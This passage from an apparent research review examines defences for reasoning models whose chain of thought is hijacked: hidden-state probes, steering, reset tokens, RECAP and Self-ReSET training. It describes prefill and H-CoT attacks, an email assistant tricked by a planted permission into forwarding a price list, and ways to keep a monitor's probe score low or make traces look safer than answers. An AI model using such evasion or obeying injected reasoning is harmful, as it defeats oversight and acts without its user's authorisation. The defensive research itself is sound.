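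The probes did not always transfer to new data. One set, trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, scored between 72.0% and 87.5% on a second dataset, Aegis, for the five Qwen and Llama-based models. For the two Gemma 4 models, it scored 30.7% and 46.2%, which is worse than guessing. Testing only on WildGuardMix would not have revealed this problem. The researchers recovered much of the loss by classifying the shape of the whole score curve, using features such as its final level and its largest drop. This raised the Gemma scores to 80.2% and 83.5%, and retraining the curve classifier on Aegis data raised them above 90%.

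Accuracy improved as the probe covered more of the trace, levelling off at around 1,000 tokens. A check that interrupts early therefore relies on a less accurate forecast. For the email assistant, the most accurate forecast would come just before it starts to act, which is also the last chance to stop it.

### Reasoning that looks harmless before a harmful answer

A probe is most useful when the reasoning looks harmless but the answer is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that this happened in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. Their probes caught about 40% of these cases at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless samples. Using the shape of the score curve made no significant difference.

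The term "hidden harm" may overstate what these examples show. In one, a user asks for prank call ideas, the model reasons that the pranks should be harmless, and the answer suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker in an emergency. In another, a user asks for simulated bullying messages for research, and the model plans to write realistic examples without real harm, then writes messages encouraging suicide. The second answer is clearly harmful, but neither trace conceals a plan. In both cases, the model judged the task acceptable and then carried it out badly. Some mismatches may also be labelling errors, since a safety classifier, WildGuard, labelled both the reasoning and the answers.

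Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, found much lower rates with a stricter definition. They gave 41,000 prompts, mostly from collections of harmful requests and attacks, to each of 15 reasoning models. Two language models scored the trace and the answer separately, from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, and a score of 4 or more on any principle made that part unsafe. The researchers call an unsafe answer after safe reasoning an escape, and a safe answer after unsafe reasoning a leak.

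| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |

When escapes are this rare, the 5% false-alarm rate becomes a problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is an escape, about the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe performs as it did for Chrabąszcz and colleagues. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 40 of the 100 escapes and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 alarms would be a real escape. A system could respond to an alarm with a slower second check, but halting every flagged run would make the assistant very annoying to use.

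Chrabąszcz and colleagues also had language models read the traces and predict the outcome. The best result was 87.8%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading Qwen3-32B's traces, while pooled probes trained on Qwen3-32B's own reasoning reached about 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language models saw only the reasoning, whereas the hidden states also reflect the user's prompt, which may explain part of the probes' advantage.

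### Checking the prompt before reasoning begins

If the prompt already contains much of the evidence, a system could run its check before the model starts to reason. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a probe for this purpose. It reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer and measures how closely each state aligns with a direction associated with harm. For harmful prompts, this measure tends to rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones, while for harmless prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. A classifier with only 288 parameters then uses the shape of this curve to classify the prompt.

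The probe worked nearly as well on a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B as on the ordinary one, losing 1.1 to 1.7 F1 points on four datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Mohammad and Bayazıt state that the probe would miss a prompt whose harm appears only after extended reasoning, and they leave monitoring during reasoning as "an open direction". The probe would also miss anything that someone inserts into the trace later.

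One of their experiments tests whether the models use the signal that the probe reads. For 200 attack prompts that two models normally refused, they removed the harm direction from the hidden states at the layer where the signal rose fastest. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2 7B. Removing the direction at an early or late layer had a much smaller effect. The models therefore depend partly on this signal when they refuse, although they still refused most of the prompts without it.

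This finding makes the probe more credible, but it also means the model and the probe can fail together. A prompt that suppressed the harm signal would make the model less likely to refuse and the probe less likely to raise an alarm. Adding 200 harmless tokens after an attack prompt also lowered the probe's F1 score from 86.3 to 81.5. Reading the strongest signal over all layers reduced the loss, but a long reasoning trace contains far more harmless text than 200 tokens.

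### Steering the hidden states

A system can also respond to a warning in the hidden states by changing them, which is called steering. Unlike a halt, steering lets the model finish its work. Li and colleagues first computed the average hidden state for safe and unsafe examples under each of their 20 principles. Let $v_k$ be the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one for principle $k$, scaled to length 1. For a new prompt with hidden state $h$, let $g_k$ measure how much closer $h$ is to the unsafe average than to the safe one. The steered state is

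$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[g_k > \delta]\, v_k,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $g_k$ exceeds a margin $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method therefore contains a check for each principle and pushes only in the directions where that check finds a risk.

The researchers tried this on three open models, using 2,000 prompts they had kept out of the calculation. The table shows how many traces and answers were unsafe before and after steering.

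| Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 41.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 30.5% |

A prompt presumably counts as unsafe overall if either its trace or its answer is unsafe, which would explain how the overall reduction can be smaller than the separate reductions for traces and answers. On prompts from four other sources, the overall reductions were 18.3%, 39.8% and 48.0%, so about half of the unsafe cases remained even in the best case.

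After steering, MiMo produced 161 unsafe answers but only 54 unsafe traces, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered safe. MiMo's escape rate in the main study was 0.36%, or about seven cases in 2,000. Steering made the traces look much safer than the answers, which would leave anyone monitoring the text worse informed than before. The 7B DeepSeek model showed no comparable gap, so steering does not always have this effect. MiMo's result would have ranked best of the three if only the reasoning had been evaluated.

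General ability also fell by different amounts across the models. The 7B DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three standard benchmarks, while the other two had larger losses on at least some tasks. The results were also sensitive to the settings. A steering strength of 2.0 worked best, weaker steering did little, and 2.5 lost part of the benefit. Steering in all 20 directions regardless of the checks removed most of the improvement on the 1.5B model.

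The best version steers the model once, as it processes the prompt and before any reasoning exists, so it would not react to a thought that someone inserted halfway through the trace. This timing is the most important detail for hijacked reasoning. When Li and colleagues steered repeatedly during generation, the 1.5B model became less safe than when they steered it once, and the 7B model sometimes wrote degenerate text that the judges still scored as safe.

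### From harmful answers to hijacked reasoning

None of these four studies inserted text into a reasoning trace. Zhang and colleagues inserted harmful answers, and the others studied prompts or the reasoning that models produced in response. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence that such checks would work against hijacked traces, and this evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others.

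The method would probably work in the easiest case, a harmful request with an inserted thought that agrees to it. The header returns the model to the point where it normally refuses, and both the request and the agreement are visible in the context. The false-alarm rate is uncertain. A reasoning trace might trigger a false alarm by discussing danger at length before it ends in a proper refusal or a safe answer. Ordinary mathematics problems and XSTest don't test for this, because harmless requests rarely lead to such reasoning.

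It is harder to catch a trace that imitates the model's safety analysis, as in the attack by Struppek and colleagues on GPT-OSS 120B. The model would write its check with the attacker's false conclusion in context, and it might accept that conclusion a second time. A probe reads the model's hidden states instead of its stated conclusion, but the false analysis has influenced those states too.

The depth results of Zhang and colleagues do not show whether a check would work after long harmless reasoning. Their probe still worked after 2,500 tokens, but all of those tokens came from a harmful answer, so the evidence accumulated as the text grew. In Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, up to tens of thousands of tokens of harmless puzzle reasoning separate the request from the answer, and the refusal signal fades. A check might therefore miss the danger until the harmful answer has begun. Detecting it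 then would still prevent most of the harm if the software holds the answer back until a check has passed.

None of the studies reports an attack designed to defeat its check. Any-Depth Alignment takes its attack prompts from methods developed to break a model's refusals. An attacker who knows about a probe and can run the same model could also search for text that keeps the probe's score low. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge this possibility for their probe, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that knowing their score curves could help someone disguise a model's internal states. Apart from the padding test, the published success rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defense.

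Even without such an attacker, it is unclear what a probe has found when it detects something absent from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as access to the model's own safety judgement. The refusal-related features at the header support that view, as does the drop in refusals after a harm direction was removed. But a probe is also trained on thousands of labelled examples, and hidden states contain so much information about a text's subject and style that the probe can learn to recognise dangerous instructions even if the model makes no such judgement. The distinction may not matter to an operator who only wants to stop harmful output, unless the probe is applied to a new kind of harm, where the labels no longer help and only the model's own judgement could generalise.

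The email assistant presents this difficulty. A claim of permission to forward a price list doesn't resemble the violent or criminal material in the training sets, and a supplier asking about prices is ordinary business. If the software reopened the assistant's turn, the model would have no obvious reason to refuse and would probably offer to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header just before an agent acts, which is the right moment for a check. But the check has to establish whether the user authorised the attachment, and a harmfulness probe isn't trained to detect that. Ordinary code that compares the outgoing files with a list of the user's approvals would be more dependable.

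## Experiments that train models to recover from unsafe reasoning

If an added check misses a hijacked trace, the model continues as it would have without the check. Training aims to make the model recover from unsafe reasoning without being interrupted. The methods differ mainly in what the model learns from. Early ones used refusals that researchers attached to harmful text, while later ones use the model's own attempts to recover.

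### Refusals that begin mid-answer

Qi and colleagues, who described shallow safety alignment, also tried to make it deeper. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Safety training can bring this product close to zero just by making the first token very unlikely. If a prefill supplies that token, the rest of the answer may be as likely as it was before the training.

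To fix this, the researchers trained the model on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The opening was empty half the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. The model learned to produce only the refusal, not the harmful opening. These refusals start abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

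This training cut the success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens against Llama 2 7B Chat from between 42.1% and 57.0% to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the prefills tested were much shorter than the 100 tokens that the training covered, and an automated search for adversarial prompts still succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The training examples also teach the model only to refuse, not to return to a legitimate task and finish it.

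### Tokens that take text back

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token to the vocabulary so that models could withdraw what they had written. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it, but the withdrawn text stays in the model's context. This is self-monitoring in a strict sense because the model assigns some probability to the reset token at every step, and so evaluates the text so far each time.

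After supervised training on examples that contained an unsafe opening, a reset and a safe answer, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful test prompts. The researchers then used preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two responses. Some pairs favoured a reset over continuing an unsafe answer, and others favoured finishing a safe answer over an unnecessary reset. The reset rate rose to 49.9%, and unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without the reset token. The comparison model rarely answered unsafely, so many of the resets probably discarded acceptable text. The resets made users wait about a second longer on these prompts, but the model almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

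With a prefilled opening, the attack success rate on Llama fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. AutoDAN, which generates prompts that resemble handwritten jailbreaks, still succeeded 37.0% of the time, although the model reset in 84.5% of attempts. Even if every attempt without a reset succeeded, at least 21.5% of attempts must have ended in a harmful answer after a reset. In those cases the model detected a problem but went wrong again after the reset, which is the weakness of restarting with the same prompt in its context. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of their models is adequately robust to jailbreaks.

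Discarding everything is also wasteful when the fault is small. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages of good code that contain one offensive comment. Its models repeat the harmful passage between special tokens and then write a replacement. Prefill attacks succeeded 5% to 9% of the time against four small Gemma and Llama models trained this way, compared with 52% to 77% for the ordinary instruction-tuned versions.

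*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* avoids the repetition by having its models give only the number of tokens to retract. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the critic, scores the model's attempts. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains no violation, or if the model retracts a violation and continues well. The penalty is 1 for an uncorrected violation, 0.5 for an unnecessary retraction, and 0.2 for a justified retraction followed by poor text.

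Because a clean answer and a corrected one earn the same reward, this part of the training does not discourage the initial violation. The results of an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method, are consistent with this. On a set of harmful requests, the full model's attack success rate was 1%. When the researchers blocked the retraction tokens, it rose to 18%, close to the 22% for a model whose reinforcement learning had not included retraction. So the model apparently still starts many harmful answers and then retracts them. Retraction works for text that no one has seen yet, but not for actions an agent has already completed.

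### From answers to reasoning traces

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2025) applies the idea to reasoning traces. A stronger model takes a sound trace, inserts a passage that starts to justify a harmful request, and follows it with a passage that rejects the justification. For harmless requests, it inserts needless worry and then a correction. The training set has 800 traces of the first type and 200 of the second.

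The smaller model learns to reproduce the whole trace, including the lapse. Qi and colleagues and the reset-token work instead left the harmful text out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). Zhu and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks and hijacked reasoning, along with less over-refusal. However, the model may learn to perform a lapse and its correction as a fixed routine, which would give it less practice with mistakes that the teacher did not write.

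### RECAP: learning from inserted reasoning

Peng and colleagues followed their diagnostic experiment with a training method called RECAP, which inserts reasoning that would lead to a bad answer if followed and trains the model to recover on its own. For a harmful prompt, the inserted passage comes from a weakly safety-trained model, DSQwen-7B. It generates five traces for each prompt, and the researchers keep one that a guard model labels unsafe or, if there is none, the one it rates least likely to be safe. For a harmless prompt, the passage comes from a version of DSQwen-7B that the researchers had made overcautious, so it tends towards refusal.

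Starting from the inserted passage, the model being trained writes the rest of the trace and an answer. The reward depends only on the answer. A guard model scores safety on harmful prompts, and another model scores helpfulness on harmless ones. The reward does not specify how the model should recover or require it to comment on the inserted passage.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 continuations. If $R_i$ is the reward for continuation $i$, its advantage is

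$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes a continuation's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations recover and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each recovery then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical, and the algorithm discards the prompt. The method can therefore only strengthen recoveries that already happen occasionally.

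The inserted tokens are left out of the loss. If the passage has $\ell$ tokens, the training objective is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\ \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|o_i|} r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of output $i$ including the inserted passage, $r_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $N$ is the number of tokens counted. (The full version also limits how far each ratio can move the model.) Starting the sum at $\ell+1$ matters because the inserted passage comes before every successful recovery. If it counted, a good recovery would also reward the unsafe reasoning and make the model more likely to write it.

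The researchers trained models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They inserted 500 words of reasoning for half of the harmful and harmless prompts and none for the mathematics problems. The table gives results for DSLlama-8B. "Ordinary RL" means the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts without insertions. WildJailbreak and Fortress are collections of jailbreak prompts.

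| Test | Original | Supervised training | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.83 | 73.48 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
| Same requests with inserted reasoning | 45.05 | 57.51 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.40 | 71.60 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| Fortress, safe answers | 60.83 | 74.25 | 68.86 | 86.84 |
| XSTest, helpful answers | 90.40 | 80.00 | 78.00 | 91.87 |
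| MATH500, correct answers | 81.00 | 81.90 | 82.20 | 83.60 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score under inserted reasoning by 34 points, although its training included no insertions. RECAP added another 19 points, bringing the score close to what it was without inserted reasoning. The inserted text in the test came from DSQwen-1.5B, not the model that supplied the training passages. RECAP also avoided the extra over-refusal that the other two kinds of training caused. Three human annotators rated 250 answers and found a similar safety advantage, judging 92.8% of answers safe for RECAP and 82.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

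### What RECAP's ablations and stress tests found

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts with inserted reasoning from 25% to 100%. Every share gave better safety than none, but the benefit peaked at an intermediate level. When all harmful prompts came with inserted reasoning, the model did not learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. Larger shares also made it less helpful on harmless requests. These runs inserted only unsafe reasoning, whereas the full method also inserts overcautious passages, which probably help to offset the loss of helpfulness.

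Longer passages generally worked better up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness fell. The researchers suggest that the model came to rely too much on the inserted text. Another possibility is that fewer attempts recovered from such a long passage, so the model had less to learn from. Inserting safe reasoning during training gave worse results than inserting nothing, because a model can earn the reward just by continuing the safe reasoning.

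In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and closed it, so the model had to go straight to its answer. RECAP still scored 98.08 on DSLlama-8B and 96.49 on DSQwen-14B, compared with 70.29 and 73.48 for ordinary reinforcement learning. They also let the model recover, told it to start over, and inserted the passage again. Over three rounds, RECAP's score on DSLlama-8B fell only from 98.72 to 97.44, while ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 79.23 to 69.65.

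The model can't have achieved its impressive score after full replacement by monitoring its reasoning, because it had no reasoning left to write. It must have disregarded the trace when it began the answer, most likely because the harmful request was still visible. This safeguard is useful only when the request itself is harmful.

### Self-ReSET: learning from the model's own bad reasoning

*RECAP* prepares the inserted passages once, before training. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and the passages may no longer resemble them. *Self-ReSET* therefore collects new failures from the model throughout training.

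The model reasons about a prompt, and a guard model then reads the finished trace and labels each position. Let $l_k = 1$ if the trace up to token $k$ looks unsafe and $l_k = 0$ otherwise. The trace counts as an error if two consecutive labels are unsafe:

$$\text{error}(\mathbf{z}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l_k = l_{k+1} = 1 \text{ for some } k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system cuts an erroneous trace at the first position labeled unsafe, $t^* = \min\{k : l_k = 1\}$, and stores the prompt with everything up to that point, so the stored prefix ends just as the reasoning turns bad. However, an isolated noisy label can make the cut fall too early. The store holds 256 prefixes and drops the oldest when full, so its contents reflect the model's current mistakes.

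In later steps, the system takes stored prefixes first and uses fresh prompts only when the store is empty. The model continues from the prefix 16 times, and the reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful and } y \text{ is safe,} \\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless and } y \text{ is safe and not a refusal,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

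The update then works much as in RECAP and applies only to newly written tokens. The guard does not check these continuations for new errors, which prevents the system from building new failures on earlier ones. After training, the model runs without the guard.

The main comparison used 3,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The first three score columns give the percentage of safe answers, and the XSTest column gives the percentage of harmless requests answered. The last column gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

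| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B | None | 40.1 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 91.2 | 51.9 |
| | Ordinary RL | 95.6 | 70.5 | 66.4 | 95.2 | 50.2 |
| | RECAP | 95.8 | 74.9 | 69.5 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| | Self-ReSET | 97.5 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 96.4 | 52.9 |
| DSLlama-8B | None | 51.4 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 96.4 | 44.4 |
| | Ordinary RL | 99.3 | 87.8 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 46.5 |
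| | RECAP | 98.9 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 94.4 | 43.5 |
| | Self-ReSET | 98.0 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 95.2 | 56.0 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| | Ordinary RL | 99.5 | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 60.0 |
| | RECAP | 99.7 | 80.2 | 62.5 | 96.2 | 62.1 |
| | Self-ReSET | 100.0 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 62.3 |

All three kinds of reinforcement learning do about equally well on openly harmful requests. But Self-ReSET does best on jailbreak prompts for every model, and it doesn't consistently increase over-refusal or reduce performance in mathematics.

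*Self-ReSET* also measures a recovery rate, the share of traces flagged as unsafe that still end in a safe answer. On WildJailbreak and Fortress, this rate was much higher for models trained with Self-ReSET than for the original models or those trained with the other kinds of reinforcement learning. However, the guard that flags traces in this test also selected the training prefixes, so the rate mostly covers the kind of harm that guard detects.

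A more direct test started the trace with unsafe reasoning from WildJailbreak prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers, first after 50 inserted tokens and then after the full trace.

| Model | Original | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B | 13.7 / 8.4 | 31.3 / 11.5 | 38.9 / 14.5 | 74.8 / 39.7 |
| DSLlama-8B | 17.9 / 13.0 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 |
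| Qwen3-8B | 7.5 / 2.8 | 56.6 / 40.6 | 60.4 / 40.6 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

Self-ReSET did best at both lengths, but the claim that it recovers stably at any depth holds only for Qwen3-8B. Its score on DSQwen-7B fell by almost half as the inserted text got longer. The percentages are consistent with one set of traces per model (131, 123 and 106 traces), so all four versions of a model probably received the same text, most likely from the original version. If so, the trained models were recovering from the original version's mistakes, which may be easier or harder than recovering from their own.

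### The test on subtly steered reasoning

In most of these tests, the reasoning is openly unsafe. H-CoT, the attack by Kuo and colleagues that puts imitation reasoning in the prompt, is a harder case because that reasoning makes the request seem less serious than it is. *Self-ReSET* tested two models on H-CoT prompts built from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. STAR-1 and SafeChain are supervised training sets of safe reasoning.

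| Training | DSQwen-7B | DSLlama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| STAR-1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SafeChain | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary RL | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| RECAP | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5 | 37.0 |

On DSLlama-8B, RECAP scored 98.70 when Peng and colleagues inserted openly unsafe reasoning after a plainly harmful request. *Self-ReSET* reports that it scored between 40.7 and 72.4 with unsafe reasoning about jailbreak prompts, and 10.5 on H-CoT. The two papers used different training runs and judges, but those differences are unlikely to account for a drop of nearly 90 points.

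The most plausible explanation is that RECAP teaches a model how to respond once it has recognised danger, but does much less to help it recognise danger. A plainly harmful request and a trace that already contains plans for the harm are both strong reasons for the model to turn back. H-CoT weakens both by making the request look milder and adding imitation reasoning that presents it as acceptable. A near-perfect score on crude insertions therefore poorly predicts how a model will handle a more careful attack.

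The location of the attack may explain part of the gap, since H-CoT arrives in the user's message while RECAP's training passages were in the model's own turn. But in tests by Peng and colleagues, models trained with RECAP gave safe answers to between 79% and 88% of harmful requests that attackers had disguised as code, rewritten or extended with optimised text. Those attacks also arrive in the prompt, so location alone can't explain a score of 10.5. The imitation reasoning itself probably matters more, especially since it came from DeepSeek-R1, the model that both test models were trained to imitate.

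Self-ReSET's advantage on H-CoT may come from where it cuts its training prefixes. A prefix that ends at the first unsafe token often contains mostly acceptable reasoning that starts to become unsafe only at the end, which is closer to H-CoT than 500 words from a trace selected as unsafe. Attacks still succeeded 76.5% of the time on one model and 63.0% on the other. If attempts were independent, four attempts against the more resistant model would all fail only 2% of the time.

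Reinforcement learning directly on such attacks would be hard to start, because it needs occasional successes to reinforce and the original models gave no safe answers to H-CoT. A model that recovers 8.4% of the time, as DSQwen-7B did after a full unsafe trace, would succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 75% of the time, so training would have some successes to reinforce. A designer could begin with mild versions of a subtle attack and make them harder as the model improves.

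### Who trained the baselines

*Self-ReSET* used its own reimplementation of RECAP because Peng and colleagues had not yet released their code. The reimplementation kept the share and length of the insertions from the original description, but used different training prompts and a pass-or-fail reward. Peng and colleagues had found that using a pass-or-fail reward instead of a graded one lowered RECAP's score from 88.75 to 82.15 on WildJailbreak and from 86.84 to 78.28 on Fortress. The reimplementation was therefore probably weaker than RECAP at its best, although it trained for six passes over the data and Self-ReSET for only three.

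The results on Qwen models also suggest that *Self-ReSET*'s reimplementation of RECAP was weaker than the original. In Peng and colleagues' tests, RECAP raised Qwen3-4B's score on WildJailbreak from 80.72 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 90.65. In *Self-ReSET*'s tests, RECAP scored slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The model sizes differ, so this doesn't prove the reimplementation was faulty, but the Qwen3-8B comparison deserves less weight. The pass-or-fail reward alone can't explain the collapse on H-CoT, because RECAP with that kind of reward still scored 96.49 on crude insertions in the original tests.

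Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B with a reset token as a baseline. It scored 67.51 under inserted reasoning, worse than the 79.23 for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, the reset token had cut the success rate of prefill attacks to 2.6%. Both results may be right, because the original experiments used a model that produced no reasoning trace and attacked it with a short affirmative opening. Still, each new method has done best in its own authors' experiments, so a neutral comparison with released code would be more useful than another benchmark table.

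Scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Without extra training, DSLlama-8B scored 24.40 on WildJailbreak in one paper and 48.8 in the other. On Fortress, it scored 60.83 and 48.0, respectively. The papers used different judges, and *Self-ReSET* tested on a random sample of WildJailbreak prompts.

### Small models and an outside guard

None of the models in these experiments has more than 14 billion parameters, and Self-ReSET's largest has 8 billion. The results in *Self-ReSET* don't clearly support its suggestion that models with stronger reasoning benefit more from training on their own failures. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the gain on WildJailbreak was 20.8 points for DSQwen-7B, 12.3 for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for DSLlama-8B, although Qwen3-8B was the strongest of the three at mathematics. A Self-ReSET run takes about 150 GPU hours, so a large developer could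 easily test the method at a larger, more useful scale.

A larger model would also need a better guard. Self-ReSET's guard selects the failures the model trains on, and a related guard determines whether an answer is rewarded. *Self-ReSET* compares the first guard with GPT-4o on 2,935 unfinished traces. Of the traces the guard flagged as unsafe, GPT-4o also classified 94.2% as unsafe, which the paper cites as evidence that false alarms are rare. But the guard missed 904 unsafe traces. These figures imply that about 2,590 of the traces were unsafe and only about 340 were safe, so the guard missed around 35% of the unsafe traces and flagged around 30% of the safe ones. Its precision looks high mainly because most of the traces in the sample were unsafe.

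The guard's errors are tolerable in training, where a missed failure means one fewer example and a false alarm still leads to a sensible reward. But the misses are unlikely to be random. A guard will tend to miss reasoning that sounds mild, and the model most needs to learn from those traces. Self-ReSET acknowledges its dependence on an outside guard and suggests replacing the guard with a detector fitted to the model's own mistakes, such as a probe on its hidden states.

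### Monitoring, or resisting familiar text

A trained model could do well in these tests without monitoring anything. In RECAP's training, the inserted passage is always wrong, so a model can earn rewards by learning to reject passages that read like the inserted ones. Self-ReSET has a milder form of the same problem, since the model should abandon nearly every stored prefix.

Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recording where RECAP's model first reconsidered its reasoning after an insertion. If it were only reacting to the end of the inserted text, most of these moments would come straight away. Instead, 31.1% fell in the first quarter of the new reasoning, 32.1% in the second, 24.8% in the third and 12.0% in the last. The model also reconsidered on 74.2% of WildJailbreak prompts without an insertion, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In one trace, it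 decoded a request hidden in special characters and began to consider it before correcting itself.

An example from *Self-ReSET* follows the same pattern. The trained model first describes a request as concerning, then supposes that the user may be a student, and finally notices that an answer could help someone do something dangerous. No text was inserted into its reasoning, so the model is reacting to its own drift.

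Training seems to produce more reconsideration, some of it in the middle of ordinary reasoning. It is less clear what the model reconsiders. In these examples, it returns to the request and identifies it as harmful, rather than finding the step where its reasoning went wrong. The high score after full replacement of the trace is also consistent with a model that reassesses the request. The low scores on H-CoT would be expected if the request no longer looked harmful enough.

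Inserting good reasoning into the trained models' traces would be a useful test. A model that monitors its trace should keep a sound opening and abandon an unsound one, while a model that has learned the shortcut of distrusting all inserted text would abandon both. Training on a mix of good and bad openings would also remove this shortcut, as long as the model couldn't get most of its reward from the good ones.

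Neither method trains the kind of recovery the email assistant needs. Both sort requests into harmful and harmless before training begins, and the user's request for a summary and a reply is harmless. If the assistant accepts the planted permission and attaches the price list, a guard that looks for dangerous content will probably rate the result as safe and helpful, and the model will receive the full reward. Neither reward encourages the model to tell the user about the planted thought, though researchers have tried training that separately. To learn the right behavior, the model would need practice on harmless requests with false permissions in the trace, and a reward that compares each action with what the user had authorised.

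## Experiments on whether models recognise and fairly judge their own text

If the email assistant could tell that the claim of permission to forward the price list wasn't its own, it could drop the claim without working out whether sending the file would do harm. A model can't be certain from the text of a trace who wrote it, but it may do better than guessing, because inserted text may differ from its own in style and preferences. A self-monitor also has to judge its own text as strictly as anyone else's. Experiments have found that models have problems both with recognising their own text and with judging it fairly.

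### A test with harmless preferences

Wang and colleagues used low-stakes questions, such as tea or coffee, which keeps a model's safety training from affecting the result. GPT-5 wrote the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of the 1,527 questions in the final set consistently enough for them to count in its test.

The researchers inserted text into the model's side of the conversation as reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, as the first 25 or so words of an answer, or as a complete earlier reply followed by a user asking for a final choice. In the main experiment, the model under test had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which side to argue. After the model continued, they asked it whether all the text in its turns was its own, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

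The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual choice.

| Place of the insertion | Disowned the text | Disowned it but followed it | Claimed it but returned to its usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned a response that it had written. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions that a model disowns and the share of genuine text that it claims. Guessing scores 50%, and Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on tampered reasoning. It resisted the tampered reasoning in 48.6% of trials, meaning that it moved away from the inserted position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned far more of the inserted reasoning, 89%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models disowned almost none.

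The wording of the question makes a large difference. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of tampered reasoning under the strongest prompting, and its balanced accuracy reached 96% when it could reason before answering. A plainer question that didn't mention prefill attacks gave worse results than the standard one.

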